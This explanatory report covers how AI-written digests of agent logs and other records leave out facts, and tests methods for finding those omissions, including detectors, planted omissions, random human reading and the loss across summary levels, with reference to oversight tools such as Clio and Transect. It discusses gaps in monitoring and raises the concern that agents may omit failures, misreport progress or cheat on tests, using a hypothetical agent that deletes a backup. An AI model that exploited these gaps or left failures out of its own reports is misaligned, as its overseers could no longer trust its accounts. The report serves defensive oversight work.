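A direct question can reveal a fact that a model can state but seldom mentions, such as the blocked artery in Llama 4 Scout's heart-attack summaries. For an agent's log, a standard list of questions could cover what the agent deleted, which credentials it used, which checks it switched off and what it tried that failed. The model should answer from the log and quote the relevant lines.

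Someone still has to think of the questions, and a good place to start is the types of content that models tend to leave out. *Attention Flows* (2026) reports that model-written summaries of novels named fewer people per hundred words than human-written ones, so "Who else was involved?" may be worth asking about any source. Past omissions can also suggest questions.

The model can also answer wrongly, and asking about opposite statements catches some of these errors. A supervisor could ask separately whether "the agent deleted at least one backup" and "the agent deleted no backups" are true. If the model accepts both, one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to detect errors that two models shared. Depending on the dataset, 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers showed up as contradictions. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false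 statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident correct answer.

### A person reading a random portion

These methods all rely on a model to notice the fact or on a person to think of the right question. Reading randomly chosen passages of the source relies on neither, because every passage is equally likely to be chosen, however unimportant it seems to a model. The reader should list the required facts in those passages before looking at the digests, and then check which of those facts the pool contains.

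Checking a random sample of the source against the pooled outputs is a good way to estimate how many facts the pool lacks, including facts that the models would never mention, but a poor way to find one particular omission. If a supervisor reads 200 of the 2,000 entries in a log, the chance of reading the entry about the deleted backup is 10%. Suppose those 200 entries contain 12 required facts and the pool has nine of them. The pool's coverage is then about 75%, so if it contains 20 facts, the source probably has about 27. With only 12 facts checked, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is wide, from 43% to 95%, which corresponds to a total of 21 to 47 facts in the source.

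If none of the 200 entries contains a required fact that the pool lacks, the supervisor can be 95% confident that no more than 28 of the 2,000 entries do, but one of those could still record the deleted backup. Single log entries can be hard to understand out of context, so random blocks of 20 may be easier to read. The estimate is then less precise, because omitted facts may cluster in the same block.

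People also miss things, but they may miss different things than a model does. In the literature-screening test, combining one GPT-5.4 run with a human reviewer's choices identified more of the eligible papers than combining two runs did.

A detector can suggest additional passages to read. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Passages chosen this way may contain more omissions per page, but the supervisor should leave them out of the coverage estimate because it is valid only for passages picked at random.

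## Testing a detector before relying on it

If a detector doesn't flag a digest, either the digest is complete or the detector missed an omission. Measuring how often it misses omissions requires running it on digests with known omissions. The easiest way to get these is to delete facts from complete digests.

### Planting an omission

1. **Complete some digests.** Take sources like those the detector will handle in use. List the required facts in each source and correct its digest until it contains all of them.
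2. **Pick one fact.** Choose a single statement and record how serious its loss would be.
3. **Delete it everywhere.** Remove every mention, including paraphrases under other headings.
4. **Verify the deletion.** Have another person, or a model from a different developer, confirm that the fact is gone, that all the other facts are still there and that the text reads naturally.
5. **Keep the intact twin.** It differs from the edited digest by one fact, so it shows what the detector does when nothing is missing.
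6. **Run the detector on one digest at a time.** Fix the threshold first and shuffle the digests.
7. **Report both rates.** Measure detection on the edited digests and false alarms on the intact twins.

The fourth step rejects many digests. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, 55 of 126 attempts failed, some in more than one way. In 29 the fact remained somewhere in the notes, in 28 the text no longer read naturally, in 18 another fact was also lost, and in 15 some of the deleted text hadn't stated the fact. Many of these failures came from targets that combined several facts, such as "the past surgical and medical history". Fox and colleagues gave the checking models only the notes, because models that also had the transcript kept reporting that the fact was still there.

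Finding the mentions, deleting them and checking the results cost about $197 for 185 usable pairs, not counting the work of completing the notes first.

An edited digest's unedited twin is useful for testing a detector, but nobody has one in real use. A detector can rank edited digests below their twins fairly often and still be useless on single digests. This was true of the best of Fox and colleagues' eight plain judge designs.

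The test digests should also come from different sources than those used to develop the detector. Fox and colleagues used an optimiser to write prompts. One flagged 9% of complete notes during development (2 of 22) but 22% in the full test. Another ranked omissions 5.2 percentage points better than the original prompt on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on 47 new ones.

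A small test gives only a rough estimate of a detector's false-alarm rate. Even if the detector flags none of 59 complete digests, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. Edited digests made from the same source aren't independent, so adding sources is more informative than deleting more facts from the same few sources.

### Natural omissions

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. The best plain design had a ranking score of 0.94 on content that Fox and colleagues had added or altered, but 0.83 on errors in a separate collection that physicians had labelled. (That collection had no source documents, which may explain part of the difference.)

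For omissions, the difference was reversed, and both of the team's better detectors flagged a larger share of real notes with a verified omission than of notes with a planted one. Real notes tend to lack more than one fact, which gives a detector several chances to flag them. On average, the team's pipeline classified 2.0 facts as absent from each real note and 1.1 from each test note. The 87 real notes with a verified omission contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, so a detector that returns only a score may have flagged some of these notes for a different error.

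A test should include some unedited digests, and someone has to read their sources in full. Otherwise nobody knows what the detector missed, as with the detector that Lin and colleagues built. Some of the supposed omissions shown to reviewers should also be decoys, such as facts that the digest does contain, to test how readily reviewers confirm whatever they are given.

### Random and systematic omissions

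Planting omissions can make sample comparison look much better than it is. A tester can only remove a fact that the digest contains, and if a model wrote the digest, that is usually a fact the model tends to include. In the billing-agent example, digest A contains facts F1 to F6, each of which also appears in at least three of the other four digests. Comparing the samples would therefore catch the removal of any one of these facts from A, a detection rate of 100%. But the comparison finds only three of A's four real omissions, because no sample mentions the fourth, the deleted backup.

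Using the source to fill in what the digests left out solves this. After someone adds the deleted backup to digest A, a tester can remove it again and see that the comparison doesn't detect the omission.

The tester should then split the results by type of omission. For each planted fact, the tester can draw about ten new digests and count how many include it. If some do, the omission is random. If none do, it is probably systematic, although the fact's inclusion probability could still be as high as 26%. These digests should be separate from those the detector uses, since the detector can't find a fact that is absent from all of its own samples.

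A single detection rate for random and systematic omissions combined can be badly misleading. Suppose a detector finds 90% of random omissions and 5% of systematic ones. If 80% of the omissions in a test are random, the detector finds 73% of all omissions. If only 20% are random in real use, it finds 22%. None of the tests described in this section gives separate rates for the two types.

### COVERAGE-TRACE

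*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a detector that edits the source but not the digest. Changing a fact in the source should lower the likelihood of the digest as a summary if the digest includes that fact, and should lower that likelihood much less if the digest omits it.

Suppose that, according to a meeting transcript, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well. A program changes only this phrase, to "nearly two thirds". It then gives a language model the original transcript, a request for a faithful summary, and an existing summary, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that summary. The model doesn't write anything new. The program repeats this with the edited transcript and compares the two sets of probabilities.

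For a digest S with T tokens s₁ to s_T and a source X, the length-adjusted log-likelihood is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ ln p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

If X′ is the edited source, the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

A large Δ suggests that the digest includes the fact, so the omission score is −Δ. Δ depends on the replacement chosen, so the full method averages it over up to three replacements, here "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".

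Suppose the change lowers the probability of one token in a 50-token digest from 60% to 2% and doesn't affect the others. Then Δ is ln(30)/50, or 0.068. In a 500-token digest, the same change gives 0.007, so a threshold set on short digests probably won't work on long ones.

The test used 80 pairs of summaries based on 68 meeting transcripts. A person wrote one summary in each pair, and the other was a copy in which a program had removed one detail or made it vaguer, for example by changing "nearly three quarters" to "a large share". Four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

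| Change to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different pair | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, then subtract the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591–0.624 |
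| No change; use only the digest's likelihood | 0.581–0.603 |

The unrelated changes had almost no effect, so the score does respond to the chosen passage, but much of that response seems to come from the passage's wording. If the source and the digest both contain the word "titanium", replacing it in the source can make the digest less likely, even if the meaning stays the same. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore reworded the passage without changing its meaning and subtracted the average effect from Δ. AUROC fell to about 0.6, little better than using the digest's likelihood without editing the source. Subtracting a second noisy measurement would lower AUROC somewhat anyway, so the fall may exaggerate the problem. Even so, a digest that states a fact in its own words could easily get a score that suggests an omission.

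The test set has problems too. An automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding them barely changed the results (0.749 to 0.821). Many pairs also make a detail vaguer instead of removing a fact. One replaces "the internet" with "online access", which loses almost no information. The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.89 for a single replacement on one model, compared with 0.72 for the reasons behind decisions.

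COVERAGE-TRACE also needs someone to choose which fact to test for. It can test whether a digest mentions the deleted backup, but only if the supervisor already suspects that a backup matters. Each fact takes two to four passes through the source and the digest, and the method needs the model's probabilities for text the model didn't write, which many commercial services don't provide.

### How consistency-based detectors compare

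Karkehabadi and colleagues ran eight other detectors on the same pairs. The best, a small entailment model that tested whether the digest implied the chosen fact, had an AUROC of 0.640. Of the two based on consistency, SelfCheck Coverage scored 0.576, and an adaptation of ChainPoll that prompted a model eight times to check whether the digest had an omission scored 0.552.

These two results are weak evidence against comparing repeated digests. The ChainPoll adaptation judged one digest repeatedly without generating another. It also had to look for any omission, while COVERAGE-TRACE and the entailment model were told which fact to test. Karkehabadi and colleagues don't explain how they built SelfCheck Coverage, so it is unclear whether it compared new digests or only repeated its judgements.

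Oukelmoun and colleagues did generate new digests in their test on French medical summaries, and got a very different result. Based on its precision and recall, their version of SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4 flagged 86% of the flawed summaries and about 16% of the complete ones. ChainPoll with GPT-4 flagged 99% of the flawed summaries, but about 47% of the complete ones.

The size of the omissions probably explains most of the disagreement. The flawed French summaries came from reports with half their sentences deleted, while the flawed meeting summaries each lacked one detail. EmbedKDECheck, the word-embedding method, did best on the French summaries but had an AUROC of 0.501 on the meeting summaries, which is no better than guessing. Its original embeddings had also been tuned on hospital text, which may have helped with the French reports.

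Neither study tested a fact-by-fact comparison of several digests, and Chen and colleagues used answer keys, not digests, in their pooling test. How well this kind of comparison detects single omissions is therefore still unknown.

### What a pass means

A detection rate and a false-alarm rate don't show how likely an unflagged digest is to be complete. That also depends on how common omissions are. If a share π of digests have an omission, and a detector has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, then

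P(omission | no flag) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The single reasoning prompt that Fox and colleagues tested had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Suppose it checks 1,000 digests, 300 of which have an omission. It flags 111 of the 300, along with 43 of the 700 complete digests, so 72% of its flags are right. Of the 846 digests it doesn't flag, 189 still have an omission, so a pass lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 22%.

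| Digests with an omission | Flags that are right | Unflagged digests with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 3% |
| 15% | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 72% | 22% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to catch about 88% of the flawed digests for a pass to lower the chance of an omission from 30% to 5%. Reducing false alarms would hardly lower that chance. The 6.2% false-alarm rate comes from only 7 flags on 112 complete notes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Across that range, the share of flags that are correct falls from 84% to 56%, but the share of unflagged digests with an omission stays between 22% and 24%.

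The result depends more on the kinds of omission in the test. The prompt flagged 53% of the notes that kept no trace of the fact and 28% of those that kept a fragment. If every omission in real use left no trace, about 18% of unflagged digests would contain an omission.

This calculation counts whole digests. A digest flagged for one missing fact can lack three others, so repairing only the fact the detector identified may leave the digest incomplete.

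### What a check costs

The price of the model calls can be misleading, because people have to deal with the flags. Suppose a team checks the same 1,000 digests with each of the two methods from Fox and colleagues, and checks one digest per source:

| | Single prompt, three calls | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $138 | $450 |
| Flawed digests found | 111 | 74 |
| False alarms | 43 | 19 |
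| Model cost per flawed digest found | $1.25 | $6.10 |

If rereading a flagged digest against its source takes five minutes, checking the single prompt's 154 flags would take about 13 hours. Each of the pipeline's 93 flags identifies the missing fact, so if checking one takes a minute, checking them all would take about an hour and a half. Finding the other 37 flawed digests would therefore take more than 11 extra hours of reading.

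The pipeline costs less per digest when several digests share a source, because about 90% of the cost comes from listing and grading the source's facts, which it does only once per source. In the benchmark, where many notes shared a consultation, this lowered the average cost from 45 cents to 14 cents per note. This suits sample comparison, since all the samples have the same source.

Drawing more samples also takes time. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested fabrication detectors on short questions and found that increasing SelfCheckGPT's samples from 5 to 20 raised its running time from 8.4 to 14.1 seconds without improving its accuracy. Extra samples can still help in a search for omissions.

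### Thresholds on new material

A threshold that works on a benchmark can fail in real use. Fox and colleagues' single prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. Its false-alarm rate was 2.1% on 47 complete notes set aside for testing, 6.2% on the full benchmark, and 44% on the 174 real notes in which the team's earlier census had found no error. The rate on real notes ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products that generated them.

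A reader would have to deal with every flag, including the wrong ones. At the rates measured on real notes (85% detection and 44% false alarms), the prompt would flag 565 of the 1,000 digests in the example, and fewer than half of those flags would be right. A pass would be more reliable, since only 10% of the unflagged digests would have omissions.

Flagging only scores below 8 cut false alarms on the real notes to about 5%, but detection fell to about a third. The team chose this threshold and measured its rates on the same notes, so it may do somewhat worse on others. They didn't try resetting the pipeline.

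A team can set its own threshold by scoring about 100 digests that people have checked, adding anything missing. For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it can choose the threshold that flags five of them, then measure both rates on a second set. If the digests come from several products or kinds of source, each needs its own check, since an average could hide a rate like the 71% above. The team should repeat the test whenever the model that writes the digests, the prompt or the judge changes.

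The best detector for one kind of material may not be the best for another. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested methods for detecting omissions and fabrications in machine translation on human-annotated translations in 18 language directions. Conclusions that earlier researchers had drawn from a single language pair mostly didn't hold across the larger set. A team that moves from medical notes to agent logs should therefore compare detectors again, because resetting the threshold of its current one may not be enough.

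## Digests that people use to oversee AI systems

People already oversee real AI systems by reading summaries, as the supervisor does in the invented example of the billing agent's log. The published accounts of their tools contain surprisingly little about what the summaries leave out.

### Where a digest replaces the record

An AI agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, which introduces Docent. Transluce, the research lab that makes Docent, describes it as a tool for summarizing, grouping and searching transcripts. People also use it on long reasoning traces and on records of models in training.

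In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that turns a transcript into a timeline of labelled activities. They tried it on an evaluation run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to write a machine-learning paper, launched sub-agents 79 times and generated 13 million tokens. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs got the label "Hypothesising", and none got "Analysis design".

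The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the labels may have missed them. The labelling model had to choose one main activity for each output, so a hypothesis formed while debugging would count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The labelling model, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every output five times and gave the same research label each time for 82% of them, but nobody knows how often it missed something because there were no human labels to compare.

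*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects advice on such tools from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluator METR and others. In its worked example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases in which an agent had refused a task, but people who read the transcripts found clear refusals without any obvious keyword. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to find agents that cheat on tests, but gives no figures for the cases the tools miss.

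Evaluators also condense the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The scanner in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reduces a reasoning trace to one sentence and labels whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer. Its instructions distinguish ideas the model only explored from those it settled on. That distinction makes sense for a consistency check, but one sentence has little room for options the model considered and dropped, which a safety evaluator might want to know about.

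AI companies use digests to learn what customers do with their models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic uses to summarize conversations and group similar ones, with a model describing each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the broad topics with 94% accuracy. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare cases, even very consequential ones. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic switches this filter off for safety investigations, but Clio still reports only patterns that recur across many conversations.

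*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system Anthropic added for models that operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then condenses hundreds of these summaries into a report, usually on a single user's overall activity. Anthropic staff compared a set of the first-level summaries with the originals and judged 98% complete enough, including those graded "Mostly", which allowed minor gaps.

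Sumers and colleagues found the second level harder to measure and gave no completeness figure for it. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The team used the reviewers' judgements to measure how well the system classified harm. If a report left out the harmful use, a reviewer had no reason to read the interactions, so this procedure would probably count that user as correctly cleared.

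Governments have published better figures for tools that summarize public replies to consultations. An official who reads a list of themes instead of 5,000 replies is in much the same position as the supervisor, although these tools don't oversee AI. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares a UK government tool with people who separately analysed the same replies. The tool found about 75% of their 165 themes, from 57% to 85% depending on the question.

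Another UK government tool, Consult, sorts each reply under themes that officials have approved. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), reviewers checked Consult's labels for a consultation about disability benefits. Across 70,738 replies, they added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so in their view Consult missed about three times as many labels as it wrongly applied. About 3,200 replies (4.5%) made a point that no approved theme covered.

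The evaluation takes that low percentage as reassurance that the list included every common theme. The percentage is much less reassuring about uncommon themes, and the check of Consult's theme rankings excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies. DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from the UK's technology department, announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every reply, though they would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted the replies.

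MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that five local councils are testing a tool that summarises responses to consultations on their development plans. Their planning officers are checking whether the summaries capture the responses before anyone relies on the tool more widely.

### How losses build up over several levels

In 2021, an OpenAI team used summaries of summaries to help people oversee a model's training on a task that was too long to check easily. The team chose summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had versions of GPT-3 summarize short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. People could judge a step without reading the book, and the team estimated that collecting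 judgements on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

The book summaries contained important events but often left out important details. They also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

Suppose a fact has a chance r of surviving each level. Its chance of surviving L levels is rᴸ.

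| Chance of surviving each level | After one level | After two levels | After three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Checking the levels separately can hide the total loss. With r at 0.9, a checker who compares each summary with the text directly below it will find 90% coverage three times, yet the final digest lacks 27% of the required facts. The raters in the book project judged each step this way. Measuring the total loss requires comparing the final digest with the original record.

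A fact's chance of surviving can vary by level. Upper levels often have to fit more material into the same space, so the chance might be 98% at the first level, 80% at the second and 50% at the third. The fact then has a 39% chance of reaching the reader, even though the first-level summaries look almost perfect.

In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) measured this kind of loss with open-weight models on sets of roughly a hundred documents. The best intermediate summaries contained much more of the reference summary's content than the final ones, so the models had found facts and then dropped them. Names and numbers often disappeared from one level to the next. In a blind comparison of 62 examples, one of the researchers rated the summary built in levels worst 44 times, and the summary by a model that read everything at once worst 10 times. Current models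 can read more text at once, so some digests no longer need levels, but a digest of a 13-million-token run probably still does.

Some levels of summary are easy to overlook because they occur inside a single run. When an agent's history grows too long for its model to take in, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compaction loses exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. *ConCise* (2026) similarly argues that facts from early rounds fade each time a model rewrites its running summary.

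The run that Pilditch and colleagues studied had eight compactions, so an agent's closing report on its own work may be the last in a long chain of digests. A fact with a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 66% chance of surviving all eight. If the software saves the complete log, a supervisor can avoid this loss by having a model summarize the log instead.

Rare events are especially easy to lose. Suppose a system summarizes 200 agent runs and then summarizes the summaries. A login fails in 20 of the runs, and in one run the agent deletes a backup. If either event occurs in a run, that run's summary has a 50% chance of mentioning it. About ten summaries will mention a failed login, and the chance that none does is roughly one in a million. The deleted backup has a 50% chance of being left out at this first stage. Even if it is included, a second-stage summarizer that looks for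 general patterns may well drop it, because it appears in only one summary.

Summaries can also lose a pattern made up of small signs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which resentment builds through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The equivalent in agent logs might be a series of small, odd requests for access. Anthropic's two-level system is meant to find harm that appears only in aggregate, such as click fraud, but it can do this only if the first-level summaries keep the relevant actions.

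### Why the reader cannot fill the gap

Imagine two logs that are identical except that the agent deleted a backup in one of them. If both lead to the same digest, even a very experienced reader can't tell from the digest which log it came from. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this limit with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

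X is the record, Z is the digest, and A is the answer to a question asked later. I measures how much information one of these carries about another. Condensing the record can preserve or lose information about the answer, but can't add any. The model also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the question. Rejected options, negations, units and times are at particular risk of being left out because they seldom seem important when the model writes the digest.

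Knowing that digests leave things out helps only a little. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain a deletion and the digests mention it for 40 of them. The digests of the other ten logs are among the 960 that mention no deletion, and nothing in the text distinguishes them.

Software has the same difficulty. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a system answered 1,540 questions about long conversations using only summaries, and got 378 wrong. Missing information caused 41% of the errors. Others came from vague wording, as when a summary replaced "Sweden" with "her home country". Another version of the system could choose between the summary and the original conversation. On the questions that the first version got wrong, it relied on the summary 106 times, and in 96 of those cases the summary lacked the answer. That share doesn't describe the system's overall performance, because these questions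 were selected for being hard, but even a reader who can open the record may not realise when to do so.

There is less direct evidence about people. None of the evaluations above compared the decisions of reviewers who were given the digest with those of reviewers who were given the full record. The closest evidence comes from the Department for Transport. When people drew up themes without seeing the tool's list, only half of the tool's themes matched one of theirs, and the tool found 75% of their themes. In live use, other reviewers saw the list first and read a random sample of replies. They kept 91% of the tool's themes, and the tool had found 90% of the themes in their final list.

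The consultations and the matching rules differed, and the tool improved along the way, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Reviewers might also accept a reasonable theme they wouldn't have written themselves. But the figures are consistent with anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whatever they see first, and the Department for Transport acknowledges this risk.

Anchoring affects the Consult evaluation too, because every reviewer started with Consult's labels and edited them. Consult's labels matched a reviewer's for 73% of replies, while two reviewers matched each other for only 65%, and Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But reviewers who edit the same labels will tend to differ more from each other than from Consult, unless they usually make the same changes. For example, if two reviewers each change the labels on 27% of replies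 independently, both will leave the labels unchanged on only 53% of replies.

### Chance and disposition

A digest may leave out the deleted backup by chance, or because the model's training or instructions make it tend to omit facts of that kind. In the second case, generating more digests may not reveal the omission, since they may all leave out the same fact.

A model can be disposed to leave something out without intending to mislead. Anthropic instructs the model in Clio to omit private details, so it should omit them in every run. The summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe follow a set structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used. A fact that fits none of these headings could be missing every time.

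Training can have a similar effect. Raters who see only the digest, or only the text one level below it, can't penalize the loss of a fact they never saw. An agent that reports on its own work is more worrying, because training that rewards apparent success could teach it to leave out failures. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives misreported progress and omitted information as examples of what transcripts can reveal about a model's safety.

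A supervisor can test whether a model tends to leave out certain facts without knowing why it does. For example, the supervisor can take a log in which an engineer deleted a backup, make a copy in which the AI agent deleted it, and have the model write ten digests of each. If nine digests of the first log mention the deletion and only one digest of the second does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). If few digests of either log mention it, the model probably treats all deletions as minor. If the test finds no tendency to omit facts, that result applies only to the kinds of fact tested.

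Evidence of what a digest left out has to come from a source other than the model that wrote it. A second model may help, though it can have the same tendency to omit certain things. Using a program to extract recorded events, or having a person read the log, relies less on a model's choice of what to include. At a minimum, the model that did the work shouldn't write the only account of it.

### A working arrangement

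No single check covers every kind of omission, so it makes sense to combine several. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but most of its parts are already in use.

| Part | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Required items, fixed in advance | Serious facts of a foreseeable kind, even if every digest would omit them | Anything that nobody thought to ask about |
| Several digests from more than one model | Random omissions and some unforeseen facts | Facts that all the models leave out |
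| A source check on the differences | Inventions, contradictions and false candidates | Facts on which no digest says anything |
| Links to the record | Statements that the record doesn't support | Missing facts, which have no link |
| Random reading by people | Any kind of fact, if it is in the passages they read | Most events that occur only once |

For the billing agent, the required items could be the standard questions about deletions, credentials, disabled checks and failed attempts. Each item gets its own field, because a blank field is much easier to notice than a missing sentence. The field must contain either an answer with a line number or "none found".

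When the log records an event in a standard form, an ordinary program can fill in the field without a model. Transect extracts compactions, operators' messages and token use this way. These programs can miss things too. The one Pilditch and colleagues wrote to track shared files missed some activity because it didn't read some of the agents' typed commands.

The models should write their digests from the full log, not from one another's summaries. The Department for Transport's tool has models read the replies several times in shuffled order and then merges the themes, which improved the results in the department's tests. It also makes a separate list of "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. A separate list is a good idea for agent logs too, because rare events might otherwise be left out to make room for common ones.

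The source check should keep any important fact that the log supports, without requiring a majority vote. The department's tool uses a vote to sort replies under approved themes, but that task is different because the models are given the themes in advance.

Transect and Anthropic's two-level system both provide links that take a reader from a statement to the relevant lines in seconds. A list of passages that no digest cites also helps, because someone looking for omissions could start with it. *ReadingMachine* (2026) keeps a similar list of "orphans", items from the source that are missing from the final synthesis.

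Reading random passages before any digest reduces anchoring. The sample should include runs that raised no concern, because otherwise nobody learns what the digests missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and reading more from rare but critical categories.

The Department for Transport has a calculator that works out how many replies to read. With 5,000 replies and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, reading 120 gives about 95% confidence of seeing every theme. But a point that appears in 1% of replies has a 30% chance of not appearing in those 120, and a point that only five people made has an 89% chance of not appearing.

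In the billing-agent example, the extra digests and the question about deletions would together recover all four facts missing from digest A. If the agent had also e-mailed a customer, but no field covered e-mails and no digest included this one, only the random reading could reveal it.

### Cost, ignored alarms and digests that grow too long

The obvious objection is the cost, most of which is for people's time. Users of the Department for Transport's tool reported that reviewing 100 replies took 160 minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing a sample of 120 takes a little over three hours, while reviewing all 5,000 would take about 133 hours. The department estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, even with human review. Running the model can cost little by comparison. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, although agent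 transcripts are usually much longer.

Agent logs also take longer to read. One per cent of the 13-million-token run is about 100,000 words, which would take most of a working day to read. A team can't do this for every run, but it can require the fields and links for all of them. It can then save the extra digests and human reading for a random share of ordinary runs and for every run in which the agent could do serious damage.

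Alarm fatigue is a harder problem to solve. People stop paying attention to warnings that usually turn out to be trivial, and a list of everything missing from a digest will never be empty. The orphan counts in *ReadingMachine* stayed high over repeated passes and tended to rise, partly because the system used a cautious standard for treating an item as covered. Readers should therefore see only the serious candidates, each with its line in the log. This reduces the number of alarms, but a fact can then also get lost if the severity rubric underrates it. Occasionally planting an omission would show whether reviewers still notice the alarms they get.

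The third objection is that restoring every missing fact produces a digest that nobody reads. A team can avoid this by keeping the first page short and linking to a second level that holds the other recovered facts. Some evidence suggests that a second level is worth keeping. Wu and colleagues found that a model answered questions about books and film scripts better from the longer summaries one level down than from the final summary. *ConCise* recommends adding each round's conclusions to the end of a list instead of rewriting them. The list grows with every round, which is acceptable for reference material but not for a first page.

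A supervisor with five minutes could then read the first page and the required fields, and an investigator could use the second level after an incident. The team should check how often anyone opens the second level. If nobody does, any fact the supervisor needs before approving the agent's work has to go on the first page.
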